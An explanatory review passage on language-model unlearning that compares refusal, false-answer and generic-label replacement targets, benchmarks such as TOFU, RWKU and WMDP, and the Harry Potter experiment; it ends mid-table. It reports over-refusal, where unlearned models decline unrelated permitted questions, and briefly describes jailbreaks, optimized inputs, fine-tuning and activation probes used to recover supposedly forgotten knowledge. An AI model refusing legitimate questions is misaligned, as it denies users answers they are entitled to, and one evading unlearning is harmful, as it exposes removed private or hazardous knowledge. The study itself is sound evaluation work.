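# How the replacement answer used in language model unlearning affects how widely the model forgets

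## What a replacement target is and how breadth of forgetting is tested

Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, some of which is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would remove the knowledge, but it is far too expensive. Developers can also rarely find every document from which a model learned a given fact, as Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU*. Unlearning therefore usually involves a short round of extra training that adjusts the existing weights.

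That training uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains the question-answer pairs or running text that the model should forget. The retain set contains examples that the model should handle as before, often about facts closely related to the forgotten ones.

Researchers must also choose a replacement target, which is what the model should say once the fact is gone. The model could refuse, give a wrong answer, or respond as a model without knowledge of the subject would. This choice may affect how widely the model forgets.

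### One fact and seven ways to ask for it

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the novelist Stephen King's birth year, 1947, to illustrate the difficulty. A user can ask for the birth year in many forms.

| Question form | Example | Output that gives the fact away |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Paraphrase | What is Stephen King's year of birth? | 1947 |
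| Fill-in-the-blank | Stephen King was born in the year ____. | 1947 |
| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? (A) 1947 (B) 1939 (C) 1952 (D) 1961 | A |
| Spelled-out answer | When was Stephen King born? Answer one character at a time. | 1, 9, 4, 7 |
| Another language | En quelle année Stephen King est-il né ? | 1947 |
| Follow-up turn | After a question about who wrote *The Shining*: And when was he born? | 1947 |

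A model that forgets the answer in one row may still give it in the next. Language models process text as tokens, and the letter A is a different token from those that make up "1947", so training that makes "1947" improbable after King's name can leave the model able to pick option A. The spelled-out form has a similar effect, since digits written singly can be different tokens from the year written whole. Ye and colleagues included multiple-choice and character-by-character items in their ORT benchmark for this reason. The fill-in-the-blank item keeps the original answer but doesn't phrase the prompt as a question, and the follow-up turn leaves out King's name.

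Breadth of forgetting is the extent to which a model forgets a fact when asked about it in ways not used in training, while still recalling other facts. In an early paper on the subject, *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) listed generalization to unseen prompts among their goals. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) warned in *TOFU* that an algorithm might change a model's outputs only around a particular query, creating a "false promise of unlearning".

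### What the model learns to say instead

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls unlearning "targeted" when researchers specify the new response and "untargeted" when they only suppress the old one. Replacement targets come in three main kinds.

A refusal target trains the model to answer "When was Stephen King born?" with "I don't know." Maini and colleagues drew on 100 wordings of this reply. None of them depends on the question, so the same list can be used for King's birth year, his home town and the title of his first novel.

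An alternative answer is fluent, specific and false, such as "Stephen King was born in 1952." In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) obtain such answers by showing the model a question with its true answer and asking for a version of the answer with changed facts. They sample several per question so that the model does not become certain of one falsehood.

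Generic labels are set for each token in running text. After the words "Stephen King was born in", a model that had never read about him would spread its probability over many places and years. The label at that position approximates this distribution, while harmless words such as "was born in" keep their usual predictions. The best-known version of this approach comes from an experiment on the Harry Potter books.

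Researchers disagree about which of these replies is desirable, for reasons separate from breadth. Yao and colleagues hold that no answer is better than a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues also prefer a plain show of ignorance, because people may believe and repeat a plausible falsehood, and the person concerned may have to disclose the truth to correct it. Mekala and colleagues instead want the model to behave as if it had never seen the forgotten material. They argue that such a model would still answer fluently, and that nonsense could reveal that something had been deleted. A result from Yuan and colleagues supports the claim about fluent answers. They trained a model on TOFU's invented authors with some left out, then asked it about the missing ones. The language model GPT-4o judged the replies to 74% of the questions to be hallucinations. Language models thus tend to make things up when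 they don't know the answer, so a model that says "I don't know" behaves differently from one that never learned the fact.

### The training objective

Most unlearning methods that retrain the weights minimize a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain term is usually the ordinary training loss on the correct answers in the retain set. A common variant instead penalizes differences between the model's predictions on that set and the original model's.

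The replacement enters through the forget term. The simplest choice is cross-entropy, the loss of ordinary language model training, applied to the replacement:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y'_t \mid x,\, y'_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y'$ is the replacement, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y'_t$, and $y'_{<t}$ is the replacement tokens before it. The probability the model gives to $y'_t$ is $p_\theta(\cdot)$. Researchers average the loss over all examples in the forget set. The loss falls as the replacement becomes more probable.

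This expression does not include the original answer. After "When was Stephen King born?", the probability of "1947" falls only because other words, such as the opening "I" of "I don't know", become more likely. The loss does not act directly on the probability of "1947" after "Stephen King was born in the year". If the fact becomes harder to retrieve there, that is a side effect of the weight changes.

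Direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers first used to teach chatbots the kind of answer people prefer, includes the original answer explicitly. Applied to unlearning, it takes the replacement $y'$ as the preferred answer and the original answer $y$ as the rejected one. Mekala and colleagues write it as:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

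The subscript "ref" marks a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more probable the replacement has become since then, and the second measures the same for the original answer. Both are zero at the start. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases, so the loss falls as the first logarithm grows relative to the second. Once the difference is large, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and further training changes little. A larger constant $\beta$ makes this happen at a smaller difference, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

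Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the original answer and the replacement, it can also fall when the original becomes very unlikely and the replacement's probability barely changes. When a DPO run uses a refusal as the preferred answer, much of the forgetting may therefore come from training against "1947" and little from the refusal.

Some objectives supply no replacement answer. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase the cross-entropy of the original answer, so "1947" becomes less probable but no particular answer takes its place. When Yao and colleagues ran it for about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful prompts with blank space or gibberish, and in a failed run it also produced nonsense on ordinary prompts. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the DPO loss without the preferred answer, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it as a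 more stable substitute for gradient ascent. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on the model's internal activations. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector while keeping those on retain-set text close to their values in the frozen original model.

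### Two ways to fail

A model that answers "I don't know" to a direct question about a fact may still produce the fact when prompted in another form, such as by correctly completing "Stephen King was born in the year". Forgetting can also spread to facts the model should retain. In Jin and colleagues' example, a model that has forgotten King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. If it also declines to name the actor, the failure is over-refusal.

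Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call the two failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting, and they argue that the two pose unequal problems. The list of facts to forget is finite, but the model has to forget them under every wording and every indirect route. The facts to keep are everything else the model knows, which nobody can list, so a test can only sample them. Neither score means much alone, since a model that refuses every question would score perfectly on forgetting.

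### Why the target might matter

If every question in the forget set has the same reply, such as "I don't know", the model can lower the loss just by learning which prompts get that reply. Surface features can be enough to identify them, which might be a question mark, the name "Stephen King", or both. The correct output doesn't depend on what the question asks, so training doesn't push the model to change the part of its computation that retrieves King's birth year, 1947. The model would learn a trigger-response pattern that links the look of a prompt to a fixed reply, and the fact would still be usable. Ye and colleagues suspect that refusal training has a similar effect, tying the refusal to cues in the format of the prompt.

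Question-specific answers prevent the model from learning a shortcut in which one cue always triggers the same output. If a person's birth year is replaced with 1952 and their home town with Toledo, no single cue yields both answers, so the model's output has to depend on what the question is about. The hope is that training then changes the stored association itself, so that the change carries over to other forms of the question.

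A simpler mechanism also follows from the cross-entropy formula. The sentence "Stephen King was born in 1952" puts a false year after the same words that preceded the true one. Training on it teaches the model a new continuation for that statement, and a fill-in-the-blank item is nearly the same statement. "I don't know" competes with the true answer only at the start of a reply.

Mekala and colleagues give another reason to prefer alternative answers. They argue that a stock refusal is far from anything the model would have said, so training has to change the weights more drastically, which makes the model's responses somewhat worse.

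All of this is a hypothesis. Its weak point is that a model can memorize "1952" as the reply to one particular wording and keep 1947 for all the others, so a question-specific answer does not necessarily carry over to other forms of the question. The retain set also complicates the argument. If it contains many questions of the same form about other people, each with its correct answer, then the form of the prompt no longer predicts a refusal, and King's name becomes the easiest cue to learn. The model might then refuse any prompt that names him and fail to refuse only on the follow-up turn, where his name is absent.

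Even so, experiments can test the hypothesis. If it is right, refusal training should work best on prompts that resemble its training questions and weaken as the form of the prompt changes. Its unintended damage to retained facts should appear when they are asked about in that same form. The effects of training on alternative answers or generic labels should vary less with the form of the prompt.

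### Where researchers test it

Researchers in this area often use three sets of test questions. One is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors generated by the language model GPT-4. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors.

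RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) covers 200 famous people whom the model already knows from its original training, including King. Its 13,131 probes of forgotten facts include fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and nine kinds of harder prompt, such as multiple choice, reversed questions and questions in French, German or Spanish. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains several thousand expert-written, four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's accuracy falls on these questions but its scores hold on tests of general knowledge and fluency.

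The three benchmarks differ considerably in how much they show about breadth. Only RWKU varies the form of its test items by design. TOFU's standard evaluation repeats the training questions, so it measures little about forgetting in other forms unless researchers add some. WMDP uses only multiple-choice questions, but this form is always new to the unlearning process because the training material is scientific papers and documents from GitHub. A refusal cannot be a correct answer to a WMDP question because the only options are four letters.

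Test results also depend on how replies are scored. Jin and colleagues measure how much of the reference answer reappears in the model's reply, so any refusal lowers the score, whether or not the knowledge is gone. Maini and colleagues add the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one. It can detect when a model declines to answer but still gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones. However, the ratio is not neutral between targets, because its false answers keep the template of the true answer and change the facts, as alternative answers do. Training on alternative answers therefore almost directly changes the quantity the test measures.

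### Four things that change together

A clean experiment would change only the target. Most published comparisons change up to four things at once: the target, the loss, the format of the training data and the strength of the training. RWKU's results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, show how much this matters. The figures are average scores out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. "Full" means that training could change all the weights, and "LoRA" means that it changed only a small set of added weights.

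| Training | Forgotten facts, fill-in-the-blank | Forgotten facts, direct question | Neighbouring facts, fill-in-the-blank | Neighbouring facts, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 95.6 | 85.3 |
| Refusals, cross-entropy, full | 72.7 | 13.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 |
| Refusals, cross-entropy, LoRA | 85.4 | 49.6 | 87.3 | 74.1 |
| False descriptions, DPO, full | 46.3 | 38.5 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
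| False descriptions, DPO, LoRA | 75.3 | 65.4 | 90.0 | 81.5 |
| No replacement, NPO, full | 33.4 | 21.0 | 76.0 | 69.9 |

Refusal training that can update all the model's weights leaves some knowledge of the forgotten person intact and also damages neighbouring facts. Scores on direct questions about the person fall from 76.4 to 13.4, but scores on fill-in-the-blank items fall by only 13 points. The damage to neighbouring facts also appears mainly on direct questions. A learned trigger-response pattern would produce this unevenness. Training on false descriptions has a much more even effect across question types, and the choice of replacement target might explain the difference.

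The NPO row is evidence against that reading, because NPO has no replacement and its profile is nearly as flat. NPO and the DPO runs both used descriptive text about the person, whereas the refusal runs used questions, so the data format alone could explain the contrast. RWKU also supplies no retain set, so nothing in these runs taught the model which questions to keep answering. That may have contributed to the over-refusal.

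The effect of refusal training also depended on the strength of training and on the model. With LoRA, refusal training lowered the score on direct questions only to 49.6 and left the score on fill-in-the-blank items unchanged. On Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, full refusal training changed almost nothing. Refusals did carry over to many disguised versions of a question, though not to incomplete sentences. On the nine kinds of harder prompt, the fully trained refusal model fell from 77.7 to 22.8, slightly below NPO at 24.8 and well below DPO at 41.6.

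Method names are a poor guide to what researchers varied. "DPO" in RWKU means training towards fabricated descriptions, but Ye and colleagues use the name for training towards refusals. Maini and colleagues use "preference optimization" to mean cross-entropy on "I don't know" answers plus a retain term, which they adopted after finding the original DPO loss unstable.

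## Generic labels: the Harry Potter experiment and its successors

The Harry Potter experiment used generic labels, which none of the RWKU runs did. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat behave roughly as if its training data had never included the books. The unlearning run took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for Meta's pretraining of the model.

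Eldan and Russinovich got poor results from gradient ascent, and they use two sentences to explain why. In the first, Harry introduces himself with "My name is ___". Training against the correct continuation, "Harry", would mostly damage the model's ability to predict what can follow "my name is". The second is "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___", where the original model gives nearly all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Making "Ron" unlikely takes many training steps, and "Hermione" then becomes the most likely answer. In both cases, the model has to be trained toward a sensible alternative. They therefore give every token in the books a generic label, which they estimate by combining two techniques.

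### Finding the words that depend on the books

Eldan and Russinovich begin the first technique by training a copy of the model for three more passes over the forget set, which contains 2.1 million tokens from the Harry Potter books and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" model leans towards Harry Potter even when nothing in the prompt refers to the books. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.

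Comparing the two models shows which predictions depend on the books. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If extra reading raises a token's logit, the token is probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method lowers its score:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

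Each $v$ is a list of logits, one per token in the vocabulary. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only increases are penalized. The size of the penalty depends on $\alpha$, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5. The label is the token with the highest generic score.

Here is an invented example for the sentence "Harry went back to class, where he saw ___".

| Next token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Increase | Generic score |
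|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 11 | 1.5 | 9.5 − 5 × 1.5 = 2 |
| Sarah | 6 | 5.8 | none | 6 |

The label is "Sarah", which fits the sentence and has nothing to do with the books. Without the ReLU, the small fall in the logit for "Sarah" would have raised the token's score to 7.

The formula changes nothing when the reinforced model scores no token higher than the original model does. Suppose, in another invented case, that both models give "Ron" 15, "Hermione" 14 and "Sarah" 4 after "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Every difference is zero, so the label remains "Ron". Eldan and Russinovich report that this often happens when the prompt names a major character, because the original model is already almost certain. Extra training can also reorder the names. If the original model scores "Ron" highest and the reinforced model, which has learned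 the plot better, scores "Hermione" highest, the formula may penalize only "Hermione" and leave "Ron" as the label.

### Hiding the names

The second technique replaces the book-specific expressions that make the model's predictions so confident. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the forget set and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with an ordinary substitute for each. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 "anchor terms", which replaces "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" with "Skyball" and "Harry" with "Jon".

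They translate each passage with this dictionary, run the original model on the translation, and use its predictions as labels for the untranslated passage. The model thus learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would for an unknown boy called Jon, who might study art or the sciences. The input must keep the original words because the aim is to break the link between Harry and magic. If the method only made the model treat "Harry" as "Jon", a user could swap the names in the prompt, swap them back in the reply and recover everything.

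The prose of *Who's Harry Potter?* suggests that the formula above produces the final labels, but its Algorithm 1 differs in one respect. It starts from the predictions on the translated passage instead of the plain baseline:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

The reinforced model, which was trained further on the books, still receives the original passage. The penalty therefore depends on how much higher its scores are than those of the original model, which receives the translated passage without the names. In the invented best-friends case, suppose the original model, given the passage about Jon, scores "Ron" at 5, "Hermione" at 4 and "Sarah" at 7. Ron's logit is 10 higher in the reinforced model, so the penalty lowers his score to 5 − 50 = −45. Hermione's falls to −46 and Sarah's stays at 7.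 Translation alone would have been enough here, because "Sarah" already had the highest score. The penalty matters more when a translated passage still hints at the books, for example through a scar that the dictionary doesn't cover, and "Ron" remains the top prediction.

In a sample passage, the label for "Harry" is "Jack". Where Hermione clutches at Ron, the label for "Ron" is "her", and where characters direct their wands into the corners, the label for the wands is "gaze". For many ordinary words, the label is the original word.

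The simple method mishandles repeated names. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", it would teach the model to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model's stories inconsistent. They therefore counted an anchor term in the loss only at its first appearance in a block of 512 tokens, and lowered the logits of substitutes for terms that had already appeared. They then trained the original model on the finished labels for about 150 steps.

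### Results on prompts that resemble the books

Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's remaining familiarity with the books in two ways. For "completion familiarity", the model continued 300 prompts and GPT-4 judged each continuation. A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as one that was only typical of them, such as a wizard the prompt had not mentioned, and lucky guesses did not count. GPT-4 proved an unreliable judge, so they also inspected the final model's completions by hand. For "probability familiarity", they took 30 prompts and added up the probability that the model gave to next tokens specific to the books.

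Completion familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 training steps, and probability familiarity fell from 0.244 to 0.006. Most of the change came in the first 20 steps. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Some associations weakened less. After a sentence about the Defense against the Dark Arts class that ends "he felt the scar on his", the probability of the first part of "forehead" fell from 100% to 19%.

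The model lost little general ability. The table shows accuracy on seven standard tests of reasoning and reading, and the results of an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributed.

| Test | Original model | Full method, 120 steps | Anchor terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
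| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

Using anchor terms alone could reduce familiarity as much as the full method, but it lowered scores more on most of these tests. Using the reinforced model alone was much less effective. Familiarity never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3", which presumably means a fall of 30% at most, and unlearning still failed on basic prompts about Harry's best friends. Replacing the anchor terms therefore causes most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model reduces the loss in test scores.

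These scores provide little evidence of how widely the model forgets, because the test prompts closely resemble the training text. GPT-4 wrote the 300 prompts from random passages of the books, with instructions to produce statements or fragments that seem to come from the series and to avoid explicit questions. The model had just trained on thousands of similar passages. A few of the published examples take another form. When asked "Who is Harry Potter?", the unlearned model called him a British actor, writer and director, the kind of falsehood that worries critics of substitute answers.

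Eldan and Russinovich also list some leaks. When asked to name famous fictional schools, the model included "Hogwarts School for Magic", which it attributed to a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. It also still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people of non-magical parentage. They describe the leaks as knowledge that anyone could get from Wikipedia, and suspect that this knowledge survived because their forget set didn't cover merchandise, theme parks and other material outside the books. "Hogwarts" may also have leaked because the question about schools contains no word from the books, whereas the training labels steered the model away from "Hogwarts" mainly in passages full of such words.

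### Eight tests of the released model

Eldan and Russinovich expected their own tests to miss things, so they released the model and invited outsiders to test it. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Using a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, they found that completion familiarity was 77% lower than the original model's, a large reduction but smaller than the 98% implied by Eldan and Russinovich's figures. They then ran eight tests.

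| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian | Less familiar than the original model, which itself did badly |
| Jailbreaks | Added one of two prompts that press the model to recall the books | Modest rise in familiarity |
| Hints in the prompt | Added the first lines of the first book, or a summary of the series | Rise in familiarity |
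| Further training | Trained both models on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000, close to the original model's starting level |
| Trivia | Asked for short answers, or a choice between two answers | Close to the original model, and better on short answers |
| Internal activations | Trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the model's activations | As accurate as for the original model on easy questions |
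| Prompting baseline | Told the original model to act as if it knew nothing of the books | Less familiar than the original model with this instruction |
| Related subjects | Measured familiarity with five neighbouring subjects | Clear losses on English mythology and the production of the films |

The forgetting carried over fairly well, since the unlearned model still scored lower than the original on the familiarity measure in Spanish and Russian, under jailbreaks and with hints. Llama 2 is weak in both languages, which limits what the language test can show. The training test is also ambiguous. Its 8,000 sentences amount to about a tenth of the series, so some of the gain after training could be new learning.

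The results on trivia questions were very different. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 questions and tested two multiple-choice versions, one pairing the correct answer with an obviously wrong one and the other with a plausible alternative from the same fictional world. The unlearned model scored only slightly below the original on both versions, and slightly above it on short answers. The classifier results are consistent with this. Even when the model answered wrongly, the classifiers could often extract the correct choice from its activations, with only a modest disadvantage on the harder questions.

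Lynch and colleagues suggest that familiarity scores overstate how well this method works. A model scores as familiar only if it writes words specific to Harry Potter, and the training labels discourage those words. A two-choice question requires only the letter A or B. This difference explains part of the gap between the measures, but it can't explain the short-answer results, because those questions often require the name of a character, a place or a spell. The model could still produce those words in reply to a question.

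One interpretation is that the model learned to respond to anything that looks like fantasy prose with bland continuations. Besides narrative, the forget set included a million tokens of discussion and encyclopedia-style text, but Eldan and Russinovich don't mention any question-answer pairs.

But the trivia differed from the familiarity prompts in content as well as form. The familiarity prompts came from random pages and could test minor details, whereas GPT-4 may have chosen well-known facts for its trivia, of the kind the model had already leaked. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would need to ask for the same facts both as completions and as questions. Lynch and colleagues also compared the unlearned model only with the original Llama 2, so their results can't show whether refusals or alternative answers would have done better on the trivia.

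The losses in related subjects show that the damage extended beyond the books. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that the model might also forget other writing about the series, such as its Wikipedia article, and proposed retraining it on whatever it should keep.

### Averaging over twenty names

Replacing a name with a single substitute may give the unlearned model the substitute's biography, because the label for "Harry was born in" depends on what the model associates with "Jon". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, address this by averaging over many substitutes. They also define the task more precisely. If the forget set contains the Wikipedia page about the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the model should forget Wattenbach but still know that his birthplace, Rantzau, is in Holstein, even though the page mentions both.

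They build the target for each page as follows:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name throughout with that of an obscure or invented person, such as "Paul Marston".
2. Instruct the original model to complete the passage about Marston, and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Move any probability that falls on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's.
4. Repeat with nineteen other names and average the results.

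A causal argument motivates the average. Wattenbach's life determines both what people write about him and how their sentences end. A model with no knowledge of that life should predict the next word by averaging over all the lives he might have had:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next token and $E$ is a possible set of facts about Wattenbach, such as "born in 1819 in Rantzau" or "born in 1923 in New York". The notation $do(X=x)$ means that the text is fixed from outside, so it gives no evidence about which facts are true. The original model contains only one such set of facts about Wattenbach, so Liu and colleagues take the others from what it would generate about different people.

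The model then learns to match the whole averaged distribution at each position. This target is softer than a label in the Harry Potter experiment, which keeps only the highest-scoring token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training requires no retain set, because "Rantzau" and the other names on the page stay unchanged and the target preserves what the model knows about them.

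Step 3 replaces the Harry Potter method's special rules for repeated names. When Liu and colleagues left out this step and used famous people as substitutes, the model began to answer about other people. For example, when asked for the birth name of the actress Dany Robin, it gave Donald Trump's.

The Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU) dataset, built for these tests, covers 100 little-known people about whom Llama 2 7B Chat could answer at least four questions. It has 476 questions about those people, 1,826 about other subjects linked to their pages, and 493 about celebrities. Training used only the Wikipedia pages, so the questions tested the model in a format that this training had not included.

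The table shows how well models withheld facts about two people they had to forget. The score, out of 100, is higher when a reply overlaps less with the correct answer and when GPT-4 judges that it gives nothing away, so a refusal counts as success. "Example answers" means up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people, placed before the real question. "Optimized input" means extra vectors that an attacker tunes until the model begins a cooperative reply.

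| Training | English | Spanish | French | Example answers | Optimized input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over twenty names | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 75.8 |
| One name, otherwise the same | 87.1 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| One name, as in the Harry Potter experiment | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Refusals | 84.2 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| No replacement, NPO | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 60.1 |

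The averaged target and the refusals both do well in every column. On these tests, a model that learned to say it didn't know revealed no more of the forgotten knowledge in Spanish or French than one that learned from averaged labels. But the refusal model was worse at retaining other knowledge. It wrongly declined many unrelated questions, even though its training included correct answers to such questions and the averaging method used no retain set. A second refusal model, which added DPO, had the same problem.

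The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the refusal model was trained on question-answer pairs and the averaging model on encyclopedia text. WPU also contains only open questions, so it lacks the fill-in-the-blank items on which RWKU's refusal-trained models revealed the facts.

Liu and colleagues also replaced people's names with aliases in the questions, such as "Pepe Batlle" for the Uruguayan politician José Batlle y Ordóñez. The averaging model's score rose from 84.1 to 88.9, while the refusal model's fell from 85.6 to 82.8. The refusal model's score would fall if its refusals depended on the person's usual name, but the change is small and only nine people had a usable alias. The original model may also know less about people under their aliases, which would raise any method's score.

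The number of substitute names strongly affects the model's answers. With one name, the answers tend to be made up. For example, when asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, the model described a Swiss-Italian physician and naturalist. With twenty names, it apologized that it could find no information on anyone called Varchi, although no training text contained such an apology. Liu and colleagues explain that the twenty conflicting biographies cancel out, so no specific answer remains likely and replies such as "I don't know" become the most likely. They report that the model gave this kind of reply to over 90% of questions, but a separate table comparing two AI judges gives 84%, compared with 49% for their version of the Harry Potter method.

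This is useful evidence on the hypothesis about refusals. It shows that a model can start to output "I don't know" because no answer is much more likely than the others, without learning a stock reply to a familiar kind of prompt.

Admitting ignorance makes the model less like one that never saw the material. When Liu and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's invented authors, both versions scored well, but the one-name version was statistically closer to a model that had never trained on those authors. That model guesses confidently, much like the one in Yuan and colleagues' study, which invented answers to most questions about missing authors, whereas averaging flattens the probabilities. A developer who uses generic labels therefore has to choose between a model that imitates true ignorance, including its invented answers, and one that admits ignorance.

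In one variant, Liu and colleagues trained on fictitious biographies of the targets instead of their real pages and got nearly the same forgetting. This is useful for privacy because the method can make a model forget a person's details without the developer needing a document that contains them.

### Adding noise to the subject

The methods so far hide a name by replacing it with another, whereas Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, blur it. They started from a benchmark, UGBench, which covers four ways of asking about a forgotten fact. If the fact is that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the test question might be a rephrasing of the original, a version that uses Charles's full name, a question about who William's father is, or a question about the birthday of Charles's son. The last is a "one-hop" question, because the model has to retrieve the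 forgotten fact before it can find the birthday.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods, nine of which were gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO, each alone or with one of two retain terms. They think the methods generalize badly for two reasons. The first is that unlearned models still seem to retrieve the fact in their middle layers. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can compute a provisional next-token prediction at each one. When Wang and colleagues did this for models unlearned with gradient ascent, the first key word of the correct answer rose rapidly in rank in the middle layers.

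Gradient ascent has no replacement target, so a stock reply can't be the cause of this result, and the result doesn't show that refusals leave the fact untouched. Retrieval in the middle layers may survive many kinds of fine-tuning, whatever the model learns to say.

The other reason is that answers can also be paraphrased. On TOFU, models often kept some probability on a reworded version of the true answer. This probability averaged 17.5% after refusal training, 9.5% after gradient ascent and 9.1% after PerMU, the method Wang and colleagues propose. PerMU, which hides the subject, thus did much better than refusal training on this measure, but only slightly better than gradient ascent, which uses no replacement answer.

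PerMU adds random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. It picks the 40% of tokens to which the model's output is most sensitive. These are often names, as words that identify the subject are about two to three times as sensitive as other words. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, the original model completes an answer about Lionel Messi's sport with "soccer" at 83% probability. With noise on his name, it has lost track of whom the question concerns, and "the" becomes the most likely word. PerMU then sets the target:

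$$p_{\text{target}} = p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the noisy version and $C$ is 0.1. The first term is a generic label because it reflects what the model predicts when it can't identify the subject. The second resembles the penalty in the Harry Potter formula. Both methods start from a prediction made without the clue and subtract some of what the knowledgeable model would predict.

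Because of the subtraction, PerMU does more than train the model toward a replacement answer. Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "soccer" to 1%, an invented figure. Its target is then 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.83, or −0.073. A probability can't be negative, but PerMU's loss multiplies this number by the logarithm of the model's probability for "soccer", so a negative value pushes that probability down, as gradient ascent would. When Phi, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, the true answers to rephrased questions kept an average probability of 29% with $C = 0$ and 23% with $C = 0.1$. At $C = 0.4$ that probability was below 1%, but the model's score on retained knowledge fell from 50.5 to 31.9. Most of the forgetting at the extreme settings therefore comes from training against the original answer.

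The next table gives UGBench's results for Llama 2 7B after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors. Overlap measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, and probability is the likelihood the model assigns to the correct answer. Lower values of both mean more forgetting. All rows used an added retain term except the model not trained on those authors and the reinforced-model method.

| Training | Trained questions, overlap | Trained questions, probability | Rephrased, overlap | Rephrased, probability |
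|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the authors | 39.6 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 12.3 |
| PerMU | 34.9 | 39.0 | 29.6 | 31.6 |
| Refusals | 36.6 | 87.1 | 27.8 | 65.4 |
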